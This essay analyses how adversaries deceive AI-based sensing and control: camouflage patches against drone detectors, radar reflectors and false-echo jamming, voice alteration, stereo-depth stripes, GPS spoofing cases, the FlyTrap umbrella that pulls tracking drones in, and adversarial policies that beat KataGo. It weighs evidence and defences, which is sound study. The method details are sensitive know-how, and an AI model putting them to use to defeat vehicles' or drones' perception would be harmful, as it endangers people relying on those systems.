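The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are uncorrelated, as an endnote in the report acknowledges. That is unlikely, because a patch's success depends heavily on viewing geometry, which changes little from one frame to the next. At 30 frames a second, a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 67 centimetres between frames, and if it passes a car 60 metres away, its view of the car turns by less than one degree. The light and the apparent size of the patch also stay almost the same. Much larger changes in angle do matter.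 In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a decal's success against a segmentation model fell from 29 percent when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

When errors are correlated, the gaps between detections get longer, but the average detection rate stays the same. Suppose the detector succeeds in 1 percent of frames. If its errors are independent, a drone has only a 5 percent chance of detecting nothing for ten seconds. If the successes instead come in one-second bursts, the gaps between bursts must average about 99 seconds to keep the same rate. A drone that hovers at an angle where the patch works might never detect the vehicle.

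Independent errors also have drawbacks for the defender. Detectors raise false alarms, so tracking software often requires several detections close together before it treats an object as real. If errors were independent and the software required three successive detections, getting them would take about nine hours on average, whereas a burst of 30 detections in one second would meet the requirement at once. Isolated detections are also harder to link. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres between detections 3.3 seconds apart, and the software must determine whether the two boxes show the same car.

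So 3.3 seconds is a fair average, but it doesn't reliably indicate how long a vehicle can stay hidden. The stronger part of the argument is that a surveillance drone can move. Flying around the vehicle breaks up the correlation and makes it likely that the patch will fail from some angles. The 99 percent was also a deliberately generous assumption, and none of the field tests came close to it with a moving camera.

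### The last seconds of an attack

A drone watching from altitude is protected because its camera misses the pattern's fine detail, but a weapon diving at a vehicle loses this protection as it gets closer. With the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, a patch 2 metres wide spans 36 pixels from about 40 metres away and would span about 143 from 10 metres, where nearly all of its pattern would reach the detector. RAND's result below 100 feet and the single success on a model vehicle both suggest that the patterns work better at short range.

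The weapon also has less time. If it covers the last 90 metres at 30 metres a second, its camera records 90 frames. Under RAND's assumptions, a patch that hides the vehicle in 99 percent of frames has a 40 percent chance of hiding it in all 90, and the chance would be higher if the errors were correlated. The weapon can't circle round for a better view without giving up the attack.

Other changes make the patch less effective. The vehicle's apparent size grows tenfold between 90 metres and 9, so a pattern that works at only one scale would take effect briefly, if at all. If the weapon comes in low, its camera views a roof patch at a glancing angle, where the simulated decals failed completely. An enemy could also cover the sides of the vehicle, but none of these tests included that.

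A model can also make mistakes at close range when no enemy is trying to deceive it. RAND's detector, trained on satellite images, labelled the Jeep a building in a close-up frame. In the photographs of model vehicles, a segmentation model's outline barely overlapped the vehicle at the shortest distance, though the separate detector still found the vehicle in nearly every frame. A model that performs well from 100 metres may therefore need training on close views before anyone can rely on it for the final approach.

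By that stage the weapon has usually chosen its target, and a tracker is following the vehicle. A patch that lowers a detector's score may not affect a tracker that already has the target's approximate position. If the vehicle is parked, the weapon could lose track of it for the last second and still hit it by holding course. These tests measured detectors on individual frames, with no tracker and no steering. RAND's photographer filmed several passes in which the drone swooped down towards the Jeep, but neither publication gives separate results for them.

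## Can radar, sound and satellite navigation be deceived?

A printed patch affects only cameras. Armed forces also find targets by radar and by listening to radio traffic, and many drones depend on satellite signals to determine their position. An adversary can deceive all three kinds of sensor, often with a false signal that would mislead a human analyst as easily as a neural network.

### How a radar makes a picture

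A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure the distance to whatever reflected them. It has more trouble separating two objects at the same distance, because its beam spreads. At a wavelength of 2 centimetres, the beam from a one-metre antenna on an aircraft is about 200 metres wide at a range of 10 kilometres, so two trucks parked 50 metres apart at that range would merge into one echo.

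Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) gets round this by using the aircraft's own movement. The radar looks out to the side and records echoes from many points along the flight path. The distance to each spot on the ground changes in its own way as the aircraft passes, so a computer can line up the echoes from one spot and add them together, while echoes from other spots largely cancel. The picture is about as sharp as if the aircraft had carried an antenna as long as the stretch it flew. The smallest separation it can resolve along the flight path is roughly

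$$\delta \approx \frac{\lambda R}{2L}$$

where *λ* is the wavelength, *R* the range and *L* the length of that stretch. For the same radar at 10 kilometres, 300 metres of flight gives a resolution of about 33 centimetres.

The result is a grey image in which vehicles usually look bright, because smooth metal surfaces and right angles send back strong echoes. SAR works at night and can penetrate vegetation and snow. But the images are full of artefacts and only trained analysts can read them well, so Zhang and colleagues at RAND consider this a tempting job for AI.

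### Reflectors on vehicles

The RAND team trained a detector on public radar images of ten types of military vehicle, set into wider radar scenes. It scored 57 percent on mean average precision, which reflects both finding a vehicle and naming its type. The team then simulated corner reflectors, which are made of metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back the way it came. A reflector a foot (30 centimetres) wide can look to a radar like an object of 500 square metres. When the team added a reflector's echo to the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect.

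Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought precision back to 56 percent. That is a simple fix for a known trick, but the test was easy because the simulated reflector was always the same size and in the middle of the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues did not try larger reflectors, which they expected could hide a vehicle completely. They still thought reflectors were a poor way to hide anything, because a bright spot attracts attention and may prompt the other side to send a camera. More recently, *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated physical attacks on radar target recognition that are meant to keep working as the viewing angle changes.

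### Deceiving the radar instead of the model

An adversary can also transmit false signals, using a device called a digital radio frequency memory. It records a radar's pulses and sends back altered copies, which the radar processes as echoes. According to Zhang and colleagues, such emitters could add noise or false information anywhere in a SAR scene and fool people as well as software. They saw no operational reason for an enemy to limit itself to noise that fools only the AI. Retraining would probably help less here than it did with reflectors, because a well-made false truck could look the same in the image as a real one.

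Emitters are hard to use well because the operator has to know very accurately where the radar is. SAR also combines echoes from a whole stretch of flight, so the false echoes have to stay consistent throughout it. Ito (2024) used simulations to explore the limits of this kind of deception in *Limitations of Synthetic Aperture Radar Reconstruction of False Targets via Deceptive Jamming*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School.

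Zhang and colleagues concluded that, apart from digital tampering, AI doesn't seem to add any weakness to SAR that an enemy would exploit in practice. That is reasonable for emitters, which would also work against a human analyst, but less secure for reflectors. The precision figures show how much a small reflector confused the model, but the team didn't compare it with human analysts, who might have coped better.

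### Disguising a voice

Zhang and colleagues also tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted recordings. They used Mandarin clips from 100 people and compared a sophisticated adversarial attack with three simple changes to the sound.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
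| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a digital recording measures the sound. Lowering it by 10 percent made identification much worse, though listeners couldn't hear the difference. The adversarial attack harmed identification far less, even though it required full knowledge of a model and about a minute of computing for each second of audio.

The comparison was unfair to the adversarial attack, however, because the attack was designed to fool transcription software, not to disguise who was speaking. It did that very well. The team altered a recording of the phrase "we plan on retreating" so that a transcription program wrote "continue forward", though a listener could hear no difference. An attack built against speaker identification might have improved considerably on the 70 percent result. Still, the experiment shows that an adversary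 may not need such an attack. The phishing pages that fooled a commercial filter with simple cropping and blurring suggest the same.

Simple methods are easier to counter. A defender can train the model on recordings at many sampling rates, or convert every recording to the lowest rate before analysing it. In a statistical comparison of the clips, the static, quiet and resampled recordings formed clearly separate groups, while the adversarial ones were much harder to pick out.

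The RAND team's adversarial clips failed when played into a microphone and sent by radio. Zhang and colleagues cite a later black-box attack on speaker recognition, FAKEBOB, that succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through the air. But most such tests are done in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. When the RAND team sent unaltered clips over a small radio, static alone stopped the transcription software from working.

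### Stripes that change the distance

Many robots and some drones judge distance with a stereo camera, which is two cameras mounted side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways between them. Near objects shift more than far ones:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

*Z* is the distance, *B* the gap between the cameras, and *d* the shift and *f* the focal length, both in pixels. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a gap of 0.3 metres as common on self-driving cars. With that gap and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels.

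If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 20 or 40 pixels lines them up just as well as 30, so the software could place the object at 15 metres or 7.5. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reported that this weakness affected every kind of system the researchers tried, including conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The car behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking.

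Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that an ordinary fence can cause the same error without an attacker. Her team says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but not every small pattern works. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch with a simple repeated pattern on an object 7 metres away, and the model estimated the distance at 7.1 metres. The patch needed a more carefully structured design to have much effect, possibly because the model could use the surroundings to identify the correct match.

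For conventional matching algorithms, the Florida team wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI matching models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of just training them on more examples.

### How a receiver finds its position

Satellite navigation also depends on measuring distance. Each GPS satellite broadcasts a signal that carries its position and the time of sending. The receiver measures how late the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance. A receiver's clock is too cheap to be exact, so it has to work out its own clock error along with its position. For each satellite *i*:

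$$\rho_i=\lVert \mathbf{r}-\mathbf{s}_i\rVert + c\,b$$

Here *ρᵢ* is the measured distance, **s**ᵢ the satellite's position, **r** the receiver's position, *b* the clock error and *c* the speed of light. The receiver needs at least four satellites because there are four unknowns, the three coordinates of its position and the clock error. An error of one microsecond in a delay adds 300 metres to the measured distance.

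The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint when they arrive that a nearby transmitter can easily jam them. The receiver then loses its position, but it can usually detect the loss. A spoofer sends stronger signals whose delays all match some other place. The receiver's equations still have a consistent solution, so it reports a precise position that is wrong.

An attacker can fake civilian GPS because the signal's format is public and the original version carries nothing to prove its origin. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said in the Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) that many ships still use only this original signal, and that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use anything else. Military GPS is encrypted, which makes it far harder to fake, though an enemy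 can still jam it.

### A drone in New Mexico and a drone in Iran

In June 2012, Humphreys's group used spoofing to make a drone descend. At the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, it tested its equipment at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on an unmodified helicopter drone of the sort that police forces used. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how the drone hovered about 60 feet (18 metres) up while a transmitter 620 metres away sent it false signals. The signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot flew it down. According to the aviation news service AIN (2012), someone took manual control and stopped the descent 10 feet above the ground.

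The group achieved only short-term control. Making a drone crash was fairly easy, but steering it precisely was hard because the attacker had to know its true position at every moment and predict how its autopilot would respond. Shepard and colleagues judged the equipment orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer, though they estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build it from scratch in a year.

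Interest in the test was high because six months earlier, in December 2011, Iran had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a CIA surveillance drone, with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it head home on autopilot, and had then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan.

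Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. They added that, according to some experts, Iran could have jammed the military signals and faked civilian GPS if the drone was programmed to fall back on it. Nobody outside the programme knows whether the drone was programmed that way. AIN treated the capture as evidence of spoofing, but WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, from a research group at the same university, noted that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how Iran got the drone intact.

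The Texas test can't confirm or rule out the Iranian account, because it used a small civilian drone with no encrypted receiver. It did show that precise control is difficult, which is slight evidence against the Iranian account, since that account ends in a landing. The damage to the drone's underside could have come from landing where the ground height differed from the base's, or from a malfunction that made the drone come down by itself.

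### Spoofing in 2025 and 2026

Spoofing is now routine near several conflicts. In May 2026 Lithuania said that Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, were diverting Ukrainian attack drones into NATO airspace. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 of these transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025. One stray drone hit a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia on 19 May. Russia denies interfering with navigation (Reuters, *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*, 2026). Jamming or a fault can also send a drone astray, and it is hard to tell the cause from the wreckage.

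Lithuania says the transmitters reach up to 450 kilometres. That is plausible for airliners but not for low-flying drones, because signals at GPS frequencies travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth blocks them. A transmitter on a 100-metre hill has a line of sight of about 450 kilometres to an aircraft at 10 kilometres altitude, but only about 130 kilometres to a drone at 500 metres.

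Counts of spoofing in aviation vary widely with the method used. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, summarised an Aviation Week article in *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). According to this summary, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recorded about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during the approach to landing. The summary also includes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 820 a day. According to the training company FlightSafety, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported a worldwide average of 900 a day in June 2025.

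Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 1,735 GPS interference events at sea between the start of the Iran war and 3 March 2026, according to ABC 17 News. They affected 655 vessels and typically lasted three to four hours. These figures cover interference in general, so they don't show how often ships received a false position rather than none.

The cause is clearer in exercises, where the organisers control the false signals. At Norway's annual Jammertest in 2026, they spent 40 minutes making a helicopter's GPS show it flying into the sea, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026).

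Ukraine also uses spoofing. Its Lima system, made by Cascade Systems, causes receivers to calculate a position in the capital of Peru, more than 12,000 kilometres away. A drone's software could easily detect such a jump, so the effect is probably closer to jamming, which deprives the weapon of a usable position, than to steering. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026), which introduces a New York Times report on Lima, says the system is apparently effective against many of Russia's best weapons, but warns that governments at war sometimes plant false information.

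Everyone nearby, including civilians, receives the interfering signals. A spokesman for the manufacturer, who was guiding reporters, had to pull over because his car's navigation system placed it in Lima. Ukraine does not run the interference around the clock because civilians also need satellite navigation. FlightSafety reports that military GPS jamming covered the area of a fatal aircraft accident in New Mexico in May 2026, though investigators have not established that it contributed.

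### Steering by sight

A drone that navigates by camera needs no satellite signal, so jamming or spoofing satellite signals can't disrupt that part of its navigation. This is the main reason to use visual navigation in places such as Ukraine, where GPS may be unreliable for part of a flight.

One method estimates how far the drone has moved by comparing each picture with the last. Small errors add up, so a drone that misjudges distance by 1 percent will be a kilometre out after 100 kilometres. The other method compares camera images with a stored map or aerial photographs, and each match corrects the accumulated error. Self-driving cars use a similar technique. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 used GPS to find its position when the automated system started up, then tracked its position mainly by matching laser scans of the street to a detailed map.

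Visual navigation can fail even without enemy interference. Darkness, fog or low cloud may hide the ground, and open water and snowfields have few features to match to a map. Rows of similar fields or houses can match several places on the map. Fighting also changes the landscape, so last year's photographs may show bridges and buildings that no longer exist.

An enemy could add to these problems by using smoke, covering or moving landmarks, or shining a bright light into the camera. Changing landmarks to mislead a drone about its position should take more work than spoofing, because a single transmitter can affect every receiver in range, while a changed landmark affects only the drones that have it in view. An intruder who altered the drone's map could also mislead it without touching the landscape.

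Russia also operates a ground-based radio alternative to satellite navigation, called Chayka, which has much stronger signals. RNTF says both sides in the Ukraine war use Chayka for some purposes, and is surprised that some advanced Russian weapons apparently do not.

### Why several sensors are harder to fool

Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, helps against deception because a trick that works on one sensor often fails on another. Zhang and colleagues point out that a patch printed to fool a camera would not fool a radar or a system that listens for radio signals.

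The simplest kind of sensor fusion is a majority vote. If an enemy can fool each of three sensors 10 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail only 2.8 percent of the time. But failures often share a cause. A low-contrast target at night may be hard for both a camera and a thermal sensor to make out, and then voting helps much less.

Voting among sensors can also reject the right answer. Suppose a truck has a patch on its roof that makes the camera's detector miss it, and its crew keeps the radio off. The radar detects the truck clearly but is outvoted two to one, because the listening system's silence counts as a vote against the truck. That system would pick up no signal whether the truck was absent or just had its radio off.

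Navigation systems usually weight their sensors instead of counting votes. If GPS gives a position *x*₁ with a typical error of *σ*₁, and the motion sensors give *x*₂ with an error of *σ*₂, the best combined estimate for honest, independent errors is

$$\hat x=\frac{\sigma_2^2\,x_1+\sigma_1^2\,x_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

If GPS has an error of 3 metres and the motion sensors 30, the software gives GPS 99 percent of the weight. This makes sense in normal flight but is dangerous under spoofing, because the receiver still appears accurate to 3 metres and the software keeps relying on it.

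The drone at White Sands had this problem. It carried an altimeter and motion sensors as well as GPS, and took its height directly from the altimeter rather than from GPS. But its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict how its height was changing, so a false speed was enough to bring it down.

The same extra sensors can expose spoofing if the software uses them as a check. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes work at East Texas A&M University on records of 96 real drone flights, 54 of them under controlled spoofing. The models used data on the drone's movement, and no GPS data, to check for signs that its reported position was wrong. A drone that detects spoofing in flight also needs another way to navigate, because detection does not give its true position.

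### The Uber crash

A system can have good sensor data and still fail to use it properly, as a self-driving car crash showed in 2018. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

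| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
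| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The radar detected her when the car was still more than 100 metres away, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. Her changing position showed that she was crossing the road. But each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The software also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

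At 44 miles (71 kilometres) an hour, the car needed about 28 metres to stop with the hardest braking its software allowed. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the woman was about 22 metres away. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues, who use the crash as a warning about military sensor fusion, concluded that the car was not really fusing its data and was trusting individual sensors as detections appeared. According to the NTSB, however, the software did combine data from all three sensors, using rules that favoured some sensors and more recent observations. The most important fusion fault was that the software failed to connect observations over time.

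The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

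After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems do the same by matching each new detection to the objects they are already tracking, whatever the current label. Otherwise, an enemy could get a similar result with a pattern that makes the label flicker, without hiding the vehicle. The drawback of keeping the history is that a decoy the system has accepted as real may stay on its target list even after later readings give reason to doubt it.

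## What happens when a false reading feeds back into control?

When a false reading makes a machine in a closed loop move, what it senses from its new position sometimes corrects the mistake. In other cases the machine keeps acting on the false reading for as long as it lasts, as the spoofed drone at White Sands did until a person took the controls.

### An umbrella that draws a drone in

Many camera drones can follow a person without a pilot. The user draws a box around the person on a screen, and the drone stores the image inside it as a reference. In each new frame, a tracker looks for the best match and outputs a box and a confidence score. The drone turns to keep the box in the centre, and flies forwards or backwards to keep it at its original size. Because a person who walks away looks smaller, the drone can hold a steady distance without measuring it.

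*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks the way a drone keeps its distance from a person it is following. The person hides behind an open umbrella printed with a computed pattern and points it at the drone. The tracker puts its box around a small part of the pattern, so the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had walked away. Earlier attacks mostly made trackers lose their target, which an operator can select again. In *FlyTrap*, the tracker's confidence stays high while the drone comes within reach of a net gun or even the umbrella.

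The geometry is simple. An object of width *s* at distance *d* appears *fs/d* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. A drone told to hold a distance *d*₀ tries to keep the width at *fs/d*₀. If the attack multiplies the reported width by *r*, the drone stops approaching when

$$r\,\frac{fs}{d}=\frac{fs}{d_0}\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=r\,d_0$$

A drone set to hold 10 metres therefore settles at 10*r* metres. If the box is half as wide as it should be, the drone stops at 5 metres. The person looks twice as wide from there as from 10 metres, but the error halves the measured width, so it matches the correct width for 10 metres and the drone moves no closer.

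### Why the error has to grow

To keep the drone coming, the reported width must stay below the stored width at every distance, even though everything in view is getting larger. For a drone set to hold 10 metres, the box has to shrink as follows:

| To bring the drone closer than | Box width, as a share of the true width, must be below | Box area, as a share of the true area, must be below |
|---|---|---|
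| 8 m | 80% | 64% |
| 5 m | 50% | 25% |
| 2 m | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5 m | 5% | 0.25% |

A printed picture of a small person cannot do this, because it grows in the camera's view at the same rate as the umbrella around it. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the drone's approach while they computed the pattern, so that it would work from each distance in turn. They call this method progressive distance-pulling. As the drone gets closer, its camera picks out finer detail and the tracker locks on to a smaller part of the pattern. The same limit on camera resolution makes roof patches lose their effect with altitude.

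The paper's theorem relates shrinkage to distance, with an extra factor for the size of the umbrella relative to the person. The proof uses lengths, but the paper defines the shrink rate as a ratio of areas, and the team's test drone also measured size by area. If the box keeps its shape, its width changes only with the square root of its area. Leaving the umbrella factor aside, halving the area would bring a drone from 10 metres to about 7.1, not to 5 as the theorem suggests. The theorem therefore overstates how far a given shrinkage pulls the drone, but this doesn't affect the physical tests, which measured distance directly.

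### Recorded frames and a carried drone

The team first tested the patterns digitally on recorded video. A frame counted as a success if the tracker was confident and its box was small enough and entirely inside the umbrella. Averaged over four trackers and a range of thresholds, the progressive pattern succeeded 53.6 percent of the time, a printed photograph of the person 36.0 percent, and a computed pattern without the progressive design 33.9 percent. The photograph had the advantage of showing the same person in the same place as the test video. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph's success rate fell to 12.6 percent and the progressive pattern's to 34.0 percent.

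The attack had a 100 percent success rate in physical tests of the loop, but the drone was not flying. An operator carried it towards the umbrella until the box returned to its original size. The team had full knowledge of the trackers and used a person and place from its training videos. The drone started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, and anything within 9 metres counted as close enough for capture. If the starts were a metre apart, four of the seven were already close enough before the umbrella opened.

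The crash results are more informative, because no run started near the 0.5-metre threshold. The progressive patterns brought the drone within 0.5 metres in all seven runs against each of the two trackers the team tried them on. The ordinary patterns never did so against any of the four trackers, as the geometry predicts for a constant error. Seven successes out of seven are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 65 percent, by the calculation used earlier for runs of failures. Because the drone was carried rather than flown, the tests also left out momentum, control delays and any sensor that might stop it before a collision.

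This difference was hard to predict from scores on recorded frames. Against one tracker, SiamRPN with a ResNet network, the ordinary pattern scored 44.3 percent and caused no crashes, while the progressive one scored 50.8 percent and caused seven.

### Three consumer drones in flight

The team flew commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never within half a metre. A recording of the controller's screen from one flight shows the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella as the drone descended and moved forward at 5 metres a second. Two lighter drones did reach crash distance, the DJI Neo in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. They follow people from only about 2 metres, so a constant error that made the box a quarter of its proper width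 would be enough to bring them that close.

Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, and it did not have the progressive design. Its pattern, computed against a tracker called MixFormer, happened to look like a standing person, which may also explain why it transferred best between trackers in the digital tests. Even so, it averaged only 18.2 percent on trackers other than its own, while ordinary patterns averaged 13.1 percent. Progressive patterns, which were the best at drawing a drone all the way in, averaged 4.0 percent, so they were the least likely to work on an unknown model.

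A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten repeated tests, so covering the person was not enough. The Adelaide field tests of roof patches lacked this kind of control test. But the team reports no flights against an ordinary photograph of a person, so the drones may have followed a picture of a smaller human, in which case an attacker would not need machine learning.

The person with the umbrella influences the drone's distance and little else. Xie's claim that it was easy to "seize control over an autonomous drone", quoted by the team's university (UC Irvine, 2026), is therefore too strong. Most of the evidence comes from within 20 metres, the usual limit for following people with consumer drones, though some umbrellas worked on phone video from 30 or 40 metres. In simulation, the patterns tolerated pointing errors of about 10 degrees but lost much of their effect by 30 degrees. A military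 drone with a zoom lens might see enough detail for the attack to work from much further away, but nobody has published a test of this.

The threat also depends on what the drone is for. If an attacker draws a surveillance drone closer than its safe distance, its owner could lose the aircraft and the software on board. A loitering munition on its final dive is already trying to reach the target, so drawing it closer would not protect anyone.

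### Checking whether the box makes sense

Some defences check whether the tracker's output is plausible. PercepGuard infers the type of object from the shape and movement of the last ten boxes, and raises an alarm if the inferred type is not a pedestrian. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it raised an alarm on 60.7 percent of attacks and 0.7 percent of normal tracking. The team then recomputed the patterns so that the false box had human proportions, and the alarm rate on attacks fell to 2.8 percent.

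VOGUES, which checks the tracker's box against a separate detector and an estimate of the person's pose, held up better. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8 to 52.4 percent when the team designed the patterns to deceive all three models at once. But an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3 percent of the time, so an operator could learn little from an alarm about whether somebody was attacking the drone. A third defence, VisionGuard, monitors the vehicle's motion for abrupt changes. It missed the attack at every setting the team tried, although that test compared just one simulated attack with one normal flight.

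Evading these checks lowered the attack's score on recorded frames only slightly, by at most about ten points. But those experiments were digital, and the team knew which defence it had to beat, so they do not show that a single printed umbrella can both look consistent and draw in a flying drone.

PercepGuard and VOGUES are vulnerable because they rely on the same picture that the attacker has altered. A drone could also estimate distance from its height and its camera's downward angle. Over flat ground, a drone 6 metres up with its camera aimed at the target 30 degrees below horizontal is 12 metres from it, whatever the size of the box. A laser rangefinder would give a more direct check. With either method, the software would have to act on any disagreement with the box-based estimate instead of averaging the two.

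### When feedback corrects the mistake

Approaching a target can also undo a deception. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested patterns earlier researchers had designed to hide stop signs from self-driving cars. They printed the signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They put those detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and realistic controls. The best attack hid the sign in 71.2 percent of frames, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour.

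The pattern accounts for only about five points of the 71.2 percent, which is a plain average over nine bands of distance. By the same average, the detector, YOLOv2, missed the unaltered sign in about 66 percent of frames, including every frame in the five bands beyond 20 metres.

The average also gives every distance equal weight, although the car only has to find the sign in time to stop. At 30 miles (48 kilometres) an hour, it needed about 15 metres to do so. Another detector, YOLOv3, still found the altered sign in 90 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and the tracker kept track of the sign in the frames where the detector missed it.

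This protection existed because the attacks were poorly matched to the car. It disappeared when Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns around the car's braking and the sizes at which the sign would appear, which raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. A defender therefore mainly needs to know whether the deception still works when the machine must act, and a success rate averaged over frames does not show this.

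An attacker can also use feedback to correct the attack. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a car with a screen on its back drove about 12 metres ahead of a self-driving car. A rear camera measured how far the victim was from the attacker's chosen route, and software displayed whichever of five patterns should steer it back. With each of two driving models, the victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. One model, SimLingo, turned in the intended direction after only 73 percent of the pattern changes, but the attack could tolerate these failures because the next pattern compensated for them.

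The car's own feedback worked against the attacker, because the car kept trying to return to its planned route. With SimLingo, the attack succeeded on 12 of 13 routes with one intersection and 10 of 13 with three. Heavy rain also weakened the attack. The team tested the physical version indoors, using a phone as the screen and a small model car told to drive straight ahead. A military attacker would also have to keep a screen in front of an enemy vehicle for the whole journey.

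### Policies that opponents can learn to beat

In FlyTrap, a fixed rule converted the box into movement. Developers now also train models to choose the movements. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An opponent can attack a policy by behaving in a way the policy handles badly, without falsifying any signal.

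The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, yet amateurs can beat it. It usually gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the program's groups, and KataGo fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. Human experts have learned to beat superhuman Go programs the same way.

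*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix this. The first was the work of KataGo's developers, who had already added examples of the trick to its training. For the second, Tseng's team put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. They then trained new adversaries against each one.

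| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two rows for the retrained program refer to different adversaries. Training the one that won 81 percent of its games took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train its victim. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, which a human beginner can learn to avoid. KataGo's developer made the same point about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the research.

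The defences partly worked. The retrained program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. More search also helped. The adversary with the 81 percent win rate won only 4 percent of games when the program searched 4,096 steps per move, but a flight controller that must act many times a second has much less time to search.

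Go should be an easy case for the defender, since both players see the whole board and can make only legal moves. But the adversaries had access that an enemy may lack, because they trained against a frozen copy of the program and could run its network on any position. To train the same way, an enemy would need a captured drone with readable software, or a very good imitation, and a realistic simulator. The Go results are therefore a serious warning about policies that an enemy can copy, but weaker evidence about those it can only watch in battle.

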